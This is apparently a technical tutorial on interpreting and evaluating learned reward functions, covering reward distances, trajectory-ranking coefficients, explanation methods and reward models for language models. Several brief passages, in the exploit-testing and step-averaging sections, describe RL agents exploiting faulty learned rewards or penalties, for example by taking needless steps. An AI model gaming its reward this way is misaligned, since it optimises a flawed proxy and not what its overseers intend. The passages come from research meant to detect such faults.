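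Some features can't change separately. For example, a spoon can't move toward a stationary mouth without changing the distance between them. A network's output means little for an impossible input that changes one such feature without the other, so a test has to change them together.

Varying a feature shows only how the reward responds, so one also has to ask the person. If a horn sounds at every hard brake in the recordings, one could ask the passenger to compare a trip with a hard brake but no horn and a trip with a horn but no hard brake. A reward that penalises the horn is wrong if the passenger doesn't mind it. Asking can also reveal preferences that the reward leaves out. Varying the distance in the Chase tree would show no change in reward below 43.3, but a pilot could point out that getting too close is dangerous.

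### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Potential shaping can make a simple reward look complicated. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) proposes searching the rewards that differ from the original only by potential shaping, finding one that is mostly zero or changes smoothly, and plotting it. In the paper's experiments, the simplified rewards were often much easier to understand.

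But the easiest reward to read need not be the one the person has in mind. In the row of cells with a goal at the right-hand end, these three rewards differ only by potential shaping:

| | Step towards the goal | Step away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Constant cost | −1 | −1 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −2 |
| Reversed | −2 | 0 |

In all three, stepping away from the goal and back lowers the total reward by 2, so the best policy is to go straight to the goal. Searching for the smoothest reward gives the first, while searching for the one with the most zeros could give either of the others. Someone who sees only the last one might conclude that the person wants the agent to stay away from the goal. Plotting a simplified reward is useful for finding strange patterns, but the sign of a single step's reward isn't evidence that the person likes or dislikes that step.

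### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing two rewards number by number is misleading because they may differ only in scale or shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both. It first converts each reward $R$ to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

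As before, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount. Capital letters stand for random states and actions. If shaping raises the potential of $s'$, the reward for arriving there goes up, but the average reward for leaving goes down by a matching amount, so the change cancels. The last term removes any constant.

EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a set of test steps, and converts it to a distance:

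$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

How close a learned reward seems to the true reward depends on the data used to compare them. In one experiment, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between a large reward network and the true reward. It was 0.210 on the data used to learn the reward, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.91, but 0.707 on the behaviour of agents trained with learned rewards, a correlation of about zero. A smaller network was slightly farther from the true reward on the first set, at 0.233, but closer on the second, at 0.598, so measuring the distance only on the first set would have led to choosing the worse network.

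Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and $G$ is the expected return under $R_A$, then

$$G(\pi_A) - G(\pi_B) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D.$$

$K$ is large if either policy often takes steps that are rare in the test set, and $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the rewards. Even with perfect coverage, where $K = 1$, a distance of 0.1 allows a loss of 1.6 times $\lVert R_A\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$. That is more than an agent would earn from a reward of $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ at every step, so the guarantee is informative only for very small distances.

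Later distances address some of EPIC's weaknesses. EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it includes steps that could never happen, such as a car jumping across town. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are inaccurate on inputs unlike their training data, and introduces DARD, a distance that accounts for the environment's dynamics. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses samples that are missing many possible steps.

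*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that also use the dynamics. Its guarantee covers any two policies instead of only the best ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a small distance as both necessary and sufficient for low regret. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. However, the guarantee applies to one environment, whereas EPIC was designed for comparisons that remain valid when the dynamics change.

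All these distances require a second reward for comparison, and outside benchmarks the true reward is unknown. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, reasoning that a result reached in several ways is more likely to be correct. But rewards learned from the same recordings may share a mistake, so it is safer to include a reward fitted to trajectories from another source.

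### Comparing rankings of trajectories

One can also compare a reward directly with a person's judgements. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call their measure the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is a version of Kendall's tau, the measure in the EARS experiments, that allows for ties:

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's judgement.

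Suppose the passenger ranks trips A, B, C and a new trip D without making mistakes. The table shows each trip's return under the passenger's own weights and under two learned rewards that put too little weight on hard brakes. All three reward functions use a weight of −0.2 per minute.

| Trip | Minutes | Hard brakes | Passenger, −0.8 per brake | Learned, −0.6 per brake | Learned, −0.4 per brake |
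|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 15 | 1 | −3.8 | −3.6 | −3.4 |
| A | 20 | 0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| B | 14 | 2 | −4.4 | −4.0 | −3.6 |
| C | 22 | 2 | −6.0 | −5.6 | −5.2 |

Four trips form six pairs. With −0.6 per brake, five pairs are in the right order and A and B are tied, so the coefficient is $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5} \approx 0.91$. With −0.4, B gets a higher reward than A, so that pair is in the wrong order and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

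A perfect score would not confirm the exact weights, because any exchange rate between three and five minutes per hard brake gives the passenger's ranking of these trips. Narrowing this range would require adding trips whose ranking depends on whether the rate is, say, 3.5 or 4.5 minutes.

The coefficient also doesn't show how serious a reversed pair is. Muslimani and colleagues give an example with four outcomes for a car: a successful drive, staying parked, a crash, and a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The returns are 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, so the gamble averages 4 and ranks above staying parked, whereas most people would prefer to stay parked. This is the only reversed pair, so the coefficient is again 0.67. But a car that accepts a 10% chance of crashing is far worse than one that brakes slightly too often, so one should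 look at the reversed pairs as well as the score.

Inconsistent answers lower the score too. A passenger who chooses A over B only 60% of the time will sometimes contradict their own true weights. Asking some questions twice shows how often the person gives the same answer, and a learned reward can't be expected to match their answers much more often than that.

The trajectories should vary widely. They should also start from the same state, because otherwise potential shaping can change the score. In a small gridworld, scores based on 12 varied trajectories were highly correlated with scores based on 1,200, but larger tasks may need more.

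### Does the coefficient help practitioners?

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for that gridworld, where an agent must find food and water. The participants could see a ranking of 12 trajectories that was presented as a domain expert's but came from the task's performance measure. Looking only at the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% with the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. They also found the choice less demanding with this help, and one participant wrote that without it, it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess".

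*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a second study, in which another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights themselves for a spacecraft-landing task. Five saw only the returns of the trajectories in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards from participants who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. With so few people, both averages have standard errors of nearly 20 percentage points. Agents trained on the task's standard reward landed successfully every time, so the rewards designed with the coefficient still left plenty of room for improvement. Participants who saw the coefficient still changed the weights 44 times on average.

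The same paper fits rewards by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. If $\Delta$ is the learned return of the preferred trajectory minus that of the other, each answer contributes $\tanh(\alpha\Delta)$, where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the contribution levels off. Answers that strongly contradict the reward therefore have almost no influence on the fit. At $\Delta = -5$ with $\alpha = 1$, the slope is about 0.0002, compared with 0.99 for the usual logistic loss.

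The choice of loss can change the weights a lot. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers fitted the weight on progress along the track to 1,429 comparisons labelled by lap time, and kept the other weights fixed. The logistic loss gave a weight of 0.5 and the new loss gave 7.0. Agents trained with the larger weight drove faster and left fewer laps unfinished. Both losses used the same comparisons, so someone interpreting either weight as the strength of a preference would be partly describing the loss function. Fitting the reward with a second loss is an easy way to find out how much an interpretation depends on the loss. One drawback of the new loss is that the answers it ignores may express a real preference that the features don't capture.

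### Training an agent to find exploits

Training an agent on the learned reward can expose faults that nobody thought to test for, because training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward. This test works best if one compares the agent's behaviour with some known good behaviour, using both the learned reward and the person's judgement.

- If the learned reward scores the agent higher and the person prefers the good behaviour, the reward is wrong.
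- If the learned reward scores the good behaviour higher, training has failed, and the reward may be fine.

Tien and colleagues saw both cases. In Feeding, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward and the good agent scored 124, although the good agent was far better at the task. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot has to run, agents trained on the reward learned from the largest dataset also did badly, but they scored 191 under that reward and the good agent scored 816. The fault therefore lay mainly in how the agents were trained. HalfCheetah's true reward was probably easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

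An agent can behave well even when its learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent whose reward ranks A first but puts C ahead of B. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C instead of B. Testing from unusual starting positions, or with some options blocked, can reveal such errors.

Training an agent on the learned reward can be impractical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid it when evaluating EARS because their tasks are long and complex. They instead use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient over 500 trajectories, and argue that it covers the whole ranking rather than only the behaviour at the top. However, all 500 trajectories come from agents trained on the true reward, so none shows what an agent would do to exploit the learned one. Where training on the learned reward is practical,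 one can add the resulting agent's trajectories and ask the person to rank them too.

Tien and colleagues also tried penalising agents for moving away from the training data. The agents learned to exploit the penalty too, and performance got worse.

### Whether people understand the explanation

An accurate description of a reward is useful only if readers can draw the right conclusions from it. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared several ways of explaining rewards. When a reward had more features, participants understood it less well and found it more demanding. Giving them the reward information directly worked well for both simple and complex rewards, but complete information increased their workload. Abstractions that summarise the features reduced this workload for complex rewards.

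These results support using a short list of named features. The prediction test suggested for reward trees works for other explanations too. If outsiders can't use an explanation to tell which of two new trajectories the reward function scores higher, the explanation has failed, even if every number in it is correct.

### Asking people for reasons

When several reward functions fit the same choices, feedback on the reasons for those choices can help distinguish between them. Mahmud and colleagues describe a car that learns from a driver who always stops for pedestrians with dogs. Dogs never appear alone in the data, so the car could learn to stop only when a pedestrian and a dog are both present. Their method shows a person the car's reward in a chosen situation and how much each feature contributes to it. The person approves or rejects this explanation. After a rejection, the person chooses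 between explanations from other reward functions that fit the data.

If the reward is linear and each explanation is a gradient, a person choosing between explanations is choosing between sets of weights. Each choice halves the space of possible rewards on average, so about seven choices rule out 99% of it. In tests with simulated feedback, adding 64 choices between explanations for linear rewards, or 256 for neural networks, improved predictions in new situations in all five domains. Gradients gave the best results in four. Explanations that used only the size of the gradient did worse in some domains because they showed, for example, that dogs mattered but not whether stopping for them was good or bad.

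People can also explain their choices in their own words. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) uses the language model GPT-4 to turn these comments into labels. The labels record which features the person mentioned, whether they approved, and whether each feature's value was high or low. The algorithm then finds the part of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest, and pushes the reward there up or down.

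Holk and colleagues asked forty online participants to judge clips of a simulated robot moving between people to reach a goal. Half gave only preferences and the other half could also explain them, with 400 comparisons in each group. The agent trained with explanations reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the agent trained on preferences alone. Holk and colleagues attribute the gain to less causal confusion, but they did not test this with features known to be misleading. The explanations may have helped simply by showing which part of a clip mattered.

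The labels also contained errors. GPT-4's labels matched a human labeller's on 86% of features and 77% of approvals. The participant had never mentioned about 12% of the features it reported. It could label only distance to people, distance to the goal and speed, so comments about anything else were lost.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people choose the clip they prefer and pick their reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A neural network learns to predict both the preferred clip and the reasons. The researchers collected 350 answers about a simulated off-road robot and trained agents on the task reward plus the learned reward. They also tried a penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards, which doesn't require people to give reasons. Three annotators judged the agents'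 trajectories without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows results for the larger of two weights on the learned reward.

| Training of the reward | Success | Chosen by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 65% | 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 68% | 67% |
| Preferences and penalty | 82% | 82% |
| Preferences, reasons and penalty | 73% | 80% |

Reasons alone helped, but the penalty helped more. With the smaller weight, combining the two gave the highest success rate, 78% compared with 75% for the penalty alone, though annotators rated both methods about equally.

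The network can predict people's reasons accurately even if its reward doesn't depend on them, because it computes the reward and the reasons as separate outputs from shared internal features. If it correctly predicts "safe clearance" as a reason, one can vary the clearance and see whether the reward changes. The person's stated reason needs a similar test. Suppose a passenger says they chose a trip because it was smoother than the alternative. They can then compare it with a trip that has the same number of hard brakes but differs from it in all the other ways the alternative did. If they still strongly prefer the trip they chose, smoothness wasn't the whole reason.

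## Reward models for language models

Developers also fit reward functions to comparisons of text and use them to train language models. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt and the partial response, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the finished response. For long responses, a designer can treat a whole reasoning step, such as one line of a calculation, as a single action. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between the responses' scores into the probability that a person prefers the first, as it does for car trips.

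Text generation is simpler to model than driving in two ways. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so the environment is deterministic. The state also contains everything written so far, so a token's reward can depend on earlier text without a separate memory. Features are harder to specify, because nobody can list in advance everything that makes an answer good.

### One score per response

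The usual reward model is a language model with a new final layer. It reads the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ and computes a list of several thousand numbers, $h(x,y)$, which are the network's internal features at the last token. The final layer takes a weighted sum of them:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y).$$

The reward model is a linear trajectory-level reward, but training changes its features as well as its weights. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Scores for different prompts therefore aren't comparable.

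Nobody can read these weights the way one reads a penalty per hard brake. The internal features have no names or units, and the network could mix the same information in many different ways. Suppose a network scored car trips using two internal features, $u$ = minutes + hard brakes and $v$ = minutes − hard brakes. The passenger's reward would then be

$$-0.2\,\text{minutes} - 0.8\,\text{brakes} = -0.5\,u + 0.3\,v.$$

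Anyone who knew the definitions of $u$ and $v$ could recover the two penalties from the weights −0.5 and 0.3. Neither weight is itself a penalty, and the positive one doesn't mean that the passenger enjoys something. For a language model, there are thousands of such definitions, and nobody knows them.

### Scoring responses, steps or tokens

| What gets a score | Typical training data | What the score can show |
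|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Comparisons, or a check of the final answer | Which response is better, but not why |
| Reasoning step | Labels for each step, or labels for the outcome | Where the reasoning may have gone wrong |
| Token | Comparisons of whole responses | Where the model's choices changed most |

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found that a reward model trained on the individual steps of mathematical solutions clearly outperformed one trained on whether each final answer was correct. To train the step model, they collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. They then used each model to pick the best of many solutions to a problem. The step-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems.

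The two models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. The large step-trained model provided the labels instead of people. Training on step labels again worked better, whatever the amount of data, partly because checking only the final answer counts bad reasoning as correct if it happens to reach the right answer.

Ranking solutions requires combining their step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the steps' probabilities of being correct. If each step has a probability of 0.95, a ten-step solution scores 0.60 and a twenty-step solution 0.36, so the longer one ranks lower even though its steps look equally good. Taking the minimum step score instead avoids this penalty for length, but lets a single misjudged step decide the result. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that on harder problem sets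 many correct solutions get a low score when the step probabilities are multiplied.

They therefore use step scores only when an automatic answer checker rejects every sampled answer to a prompt, which leaves the model with nothing to learn from. One of their models started out in this situation on 42% of the prompts in a mathematics dataset. Each step then gets credit for itself and everything after it,

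$$c_j = \sum_{k=j}^{S} r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the score of step $k$ and $S$ is the number of steps. The method compares each $c_j$ with the average for that prompt. By the paper's figures, average accuracy improved by about 20% for a small model and 12% for a larger one, relative to training without step scores.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every $c_j$ changes nothing. But adding a constant to every step score raises $c_1$ more in a longer response, so a response's length can still affect its credit.

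An average removes this effect. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, train agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Their reward for a trajectory with $N$ steps is

$$R = S^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k^{\text{step}},$$

where $S^{\text{traj}}$ scores the trajectory as a whole. If every step scores 0.5, the second term is 1 for both ten steps and twenty. With a sum in place of the average, it would be 10 for the short trajectory and 20 for the long one, and the agent could earn more by taking needless steps.

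Averaging makes a harmful step count half as much in a trajectory twice as long, so an agent could dilute it with good steps. Training also gives every step in a trajectory the same credit, whichever step went wrong. On new tasks, agents trained with this reward succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often (standard error 1.15) than agents trained with the tasks' own hand-written rules. That result reflects the whole judging system, so it isn't evidence for averaging in particular.

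### Step judgements from outcome labels

Labelling steps by hand is expensive. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIPS, which trains a language model to judge the steps of a solution using only labels for whether the final answer is correct. The judge writes out its reasoning, marks each step right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The step marks are not part of the reward, but a judge that checks the steps carefully predicts the outcome better, so training strengthens careful checking.

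The table shows scores on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none.

| Judge | Training labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | none | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | none | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with ImplicitPRM, an older method | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
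| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | steps, labelled automatically | 78.3 |

The gain from training depends on the written reasoning. When the Instruct model had to give its marks without any, training improved its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

Fan and colleagues also give a lower bound on how much the reasoning reveals about the steps. Let $Z$ be the written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $R$ what the network has computed before it starts writing. If the judge gets the outcome wrong with probability $P_e$, then

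$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about the steps. The right side is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning, minus the entropy of the judge's errors, minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which steps were correct. If two outcomes are equally likely at first, the judge is wrong 10% of the time and the steps fully determine the outcome, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits.

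This doesn't guarantee that the judge can tell which step is wrong, because knowing only that some step is wrong already counts as information about the steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting outcomes, while its step marks peaked early and then got worse. Jia and colleagues' guarantee for learning from totals also concerns the value of policies, not single steps. Designers should therefore check the step marks against some human labels, even if training doesn't need those labels.

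The gains were smaller for agents that search the web or use tools, where the Thinking model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, in which case there may be no wrong step to find. Marking steps more accurately also did little to improve the choice among eight answers to a mathematics problem, where accuracy rose from 72.8% to 73.3%.

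### The token rewards in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference model, so it is not the inverse temperature in the earlier formulas.

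This is the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score of a response. Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the score is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Each term is an implicit token reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token whose probability doubles gets 0.1 × log 2 ≈ 0.07.

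These numbers measure how the ideal model's probability for each token differs from the reference model's, not what people thought of each word. Suppose a prompt asks whether 91 is prime. The reference model begins with "Yes" or "No" equally often, and each opening always leads to the same explanation. People value the correct response, which begins with "No", 1 unit more than the other. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal model says "No" with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The token "No" then gets log(0.73/0.5) ≈ 0.38, "Yes" gets −0.62, and every later token gets zero. Readers may have objected to a false calculation in the third sentence of the "Yes" response, but the first token gets the entire penalty because it determines the rest of the response.

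In general, if $V^*$ is the best value available from a state, counting the cost of departing from the reference model, the ideal model satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

The right side is an advantage, or equivalently the token's reward plus a potential-shaping term. So, like the advantages fitted to driving clips, it is not a record of likes and dislikes.

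Real training adds another ambiguity, because here too comparisons constrain only the total across tokens. Doubling only the first token's probability has the same effect on the loss as doubling only the second's.

### Named attributes and measured text features

One way to get readable weights is to choose the features in advance. For attribute-based reward models, people rate responses on qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. A layer on top of the network learns to predict each rating, and the reward is a weighted sum of the predictions. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) object in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that the ratings are expensive and subjective, and that a reader still can't see what made the helpfulness score high. However, one can check how well each feature matches its label by comparing the predictions with ratings that weren't used in training.

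ArmoRM, a model of this kind, scores 66.5 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. An ordinary reward model of the same size from the Skywork series scores 71.8. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using attributes, because the models also differ in other ways, including their training.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, instead add four measured features to an ordinary reward model. The features are the response's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request, and how similar its meaning is to the prompt's. With $f$ as the list of these features, the reward is

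$$r = w^\top h + \phi^\top f + h^\top \Psi f.$$

The last term lets the effect of each feature depend on the text. For example, the effect of toxicity is its entry in $\phi$ plus an amount that changes with $h$, so the trade-off between toxicity and length also varies with the text.

On a dataset of helpful and harmless responses, adding the features raised the best model's pairwise accuracy from 72% to 83%, and all ten models tested improved by 7 to 11 points. Toxicity was the most helpful single feature, adding 6 points, while refusal added 2. The overall gain is surprisingly large because the features are derived from text that the network already receives as input.

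These features need less validation than discovered ones because their definitions are fixed, but a toxicity score is only as accurate as the classifier that produces it. The paper also examines which words influenced individual scores. In one preferred response, "alcohol" contributed the most because the response suggested alternatives to drinking. A reader who saw only the word and its positive contribution might think the model rewards responses that encourage drinking.

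### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can find features that researchers did not specify in advance. It is a small network that converts a model's activations into a list of numbers, only a few of them nonzero, and then tries to reconstruct the activations from that list. An entry in the list often responds to one recognisable thing, and a language model can suggest a label for it based on examples that activate it.

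Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use this method to describe a preference dataset. They work in three stages:

1. They convert both responses in each pair to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second language model uses this description to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its values.
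3. They fit a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from one feature at a time, with the difference in length as a control.

The third stage uses the same kind of regression that gave the passenger's weights, but adds a constant term and scales each feature to a standard deviation of 1. On LMArena, where users vote between chatbots, headings and lists raise a response's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowers it by 31 points.

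The sparse features are easier to read than an ordinary reward model but less accurate, with an average AUC of 0.672 over seven datasets, compared with 0.766. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, so the features achieve about two thirds of the ordinary model's improvement over guessing. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because this representation of meaning probably doesn't capture whether an answer is right.

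Movva and colleagues also compared the features with reasons that annotators had written for 5,000 choices. Using a language model to judge matches, they found that 60% of the reasons matched at least one active feature, but 33% matched at least one of four inactive features picked at random, so a good part of the agreement is due to chance. Three outside researchers found all 47 of the features they reviewed interpretable and 41 of them helpful. These ratings show that the labels are clear, but they don't establish that the labels are correct.

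Using a feature's label to change the training data gives stronger evidence that the label is right. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was largest, then trained a new reward model. The new model's accuracy on safety questions was 46%, compared with 9% for the original and 25% for guessing, and its other abilities didn't suffer.

A correct label can still mislead. In one dataset, mentioning sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that the annotators disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model that learned to penalise sustainability in general would be a case of causal confusion.

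Individual annotators can also differ from the average. In the same dataset, annotators on the whole strongly prefer lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs.

### Sparse features inside the reward model

Movva and colleagues describe the data, while Zhang and colleagues build the sparse features into the reward model itself. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer halfway through a language model, discard the later layers, and compute the reward as

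$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the value of sparse feature $i$. Only a small share of the features is active for any response, so one can list everything that contributed to its score. A feature that GPT-4o labelled as harmful advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one labelled as calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080. To compare their influence, a reader also needs to know how large their values usually are.

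The larger version scores 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the ordinary Skywork model's 71.8. Starting training with random weights instead of the trained autoencoder lowers the score to 68.4, so the sparse features contribute to the result.

The evidence for the labels is weaker. GPT-4o wrote them from text that activated each feature, and some of that text fits its label poorly. One example for the feature labelled as ethical considerations is a polite invitation to ask more questions. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of a feature active mainly in safe responses, the scores of safe responses rose and the others barely changed. This confirms where the feature is active, but because the reward is a weighted sum, the same thing would have happened with any label.

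*SparseRM* (2025) takes its feature labels from a public database. Of the ten features most important for judging whether statements are true, the paper lists four as directly relevant. One is labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks", but another is labelled "Concluding or summarizing statements", which has no obvious connection with truth.

### Mixtures of reward experts

People may want different things from a recipe and a legal answer. A mixture of experts has several reward functions and a router that decides how much each one counts for a given prompt:

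$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x,y).$$

The shares $\pi_k(x)$ add up to 1. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training produces experts that behave almost identically and a router that uses them all about equally. The paper adds three terms to the loss. The first encourages the router to use few experts per prompt, the second encourages it to use every expert on some prompts, and the third penalises experts whose preferences are correlated.

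They first tried this on questions from four areas, including cooking and fiction, without telling the model which area a question came from. Of the 50 questions that relied most on each expert, 85% came from a single area on average, compared with 61% for an ordinary mixture. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

The next table shows results on a large collection of real preferences. Label fidelity is the correlation between how strongly a component responds to an example and whether a language model rates the component's label as fitting that example. Specialisation is a component's accuracy on its own examples minus the average component's accuracy, in percentage points.

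| Reward model | Accuracy | Label fidelity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, single score | 83.5% | – | – |
| Ordinary mixture | 84.8% | 0.29 | 0.1 |
| Sparse mixture | 83.8% | 0.38 | 15.1 |
| Sparse features inside the model (Zhang and colleagues) | 75.7% | 0.09 | 2.5 |
| Sparse features of differences (Movva and colleagues) | 60.4% | 0.21 | −9.1 |

The sparse mixture is one point below the ordinary mixture and no worse than a single score. Movva and colleagues' method may do badly here partly because this collection includes mathematics problems, which they excluded from their own tests. Zhang and colleagues' method gets only 75.7% here despite its good result on RewardBench 2, so the drop in performance from making a reward model readable depends heavily on the test and setup.

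Five people rated how coherent the examples assigned to each expert were, and rated the sparse mixture's highest. Wang and colleagues also tested the experts' roles by changing the router. In a dataset with known preferences, such as clarity or creativity, they gave full weight to the expert that seemed to match a preference. This corrected more than 60% of the choices that the model had got wrong without that expert. Randomly chosen experts also changed many choices, so only part of the effect comes from choosing the matching expert.

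The labels describe when the model uses an expert, not what the expert rewards. For example, the label "requests assistance with illegal, harmful, or sexually explicit activities", which has a fidelity of 0.62, doesn't show whether the expert scores refusals higher. To find out, one would have to examine the responses that the expert scores high and low. Each expert is also still a weighted sum of unnamed internal features.

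The experts also help the model adapt to a new preference. Retraining only the router on 50 examples raised average accuracy by 26 points to 72% for the sparse mixture and by 10 points to 53% for the ordinary one. ArmoRM gained less than one point, perhaps because its fixed attributes don't cover preferences such as humour.

### Testing explanations by editing responses

If a reward model favours answers with numbered steps, adding numbered steps should raise the score and removing them should lower it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use this test both to check explanations and to train a language model to write better ones:

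1. The explainer reads two responses and proposes things that the reward model may have liked about the higher-scoring one.
2. Another language model adds the proposed quality to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores the edited responses. An explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls.
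4. DPO trains the explainer to prefer explanations that pass over those that fail.

The table shows how often explanations passed for one reward model, tested on 300 new pairs with three explanations each.

| Source of explanations | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer before DPO | 45% | 42% | 32% |
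| RewardExplainer after DPO | 65% | 59% | 48% |

If edits raised or lowered scores at random and independently, 25% of explanations would pass both tests. Half of RewardExplainer's explanations pass both.

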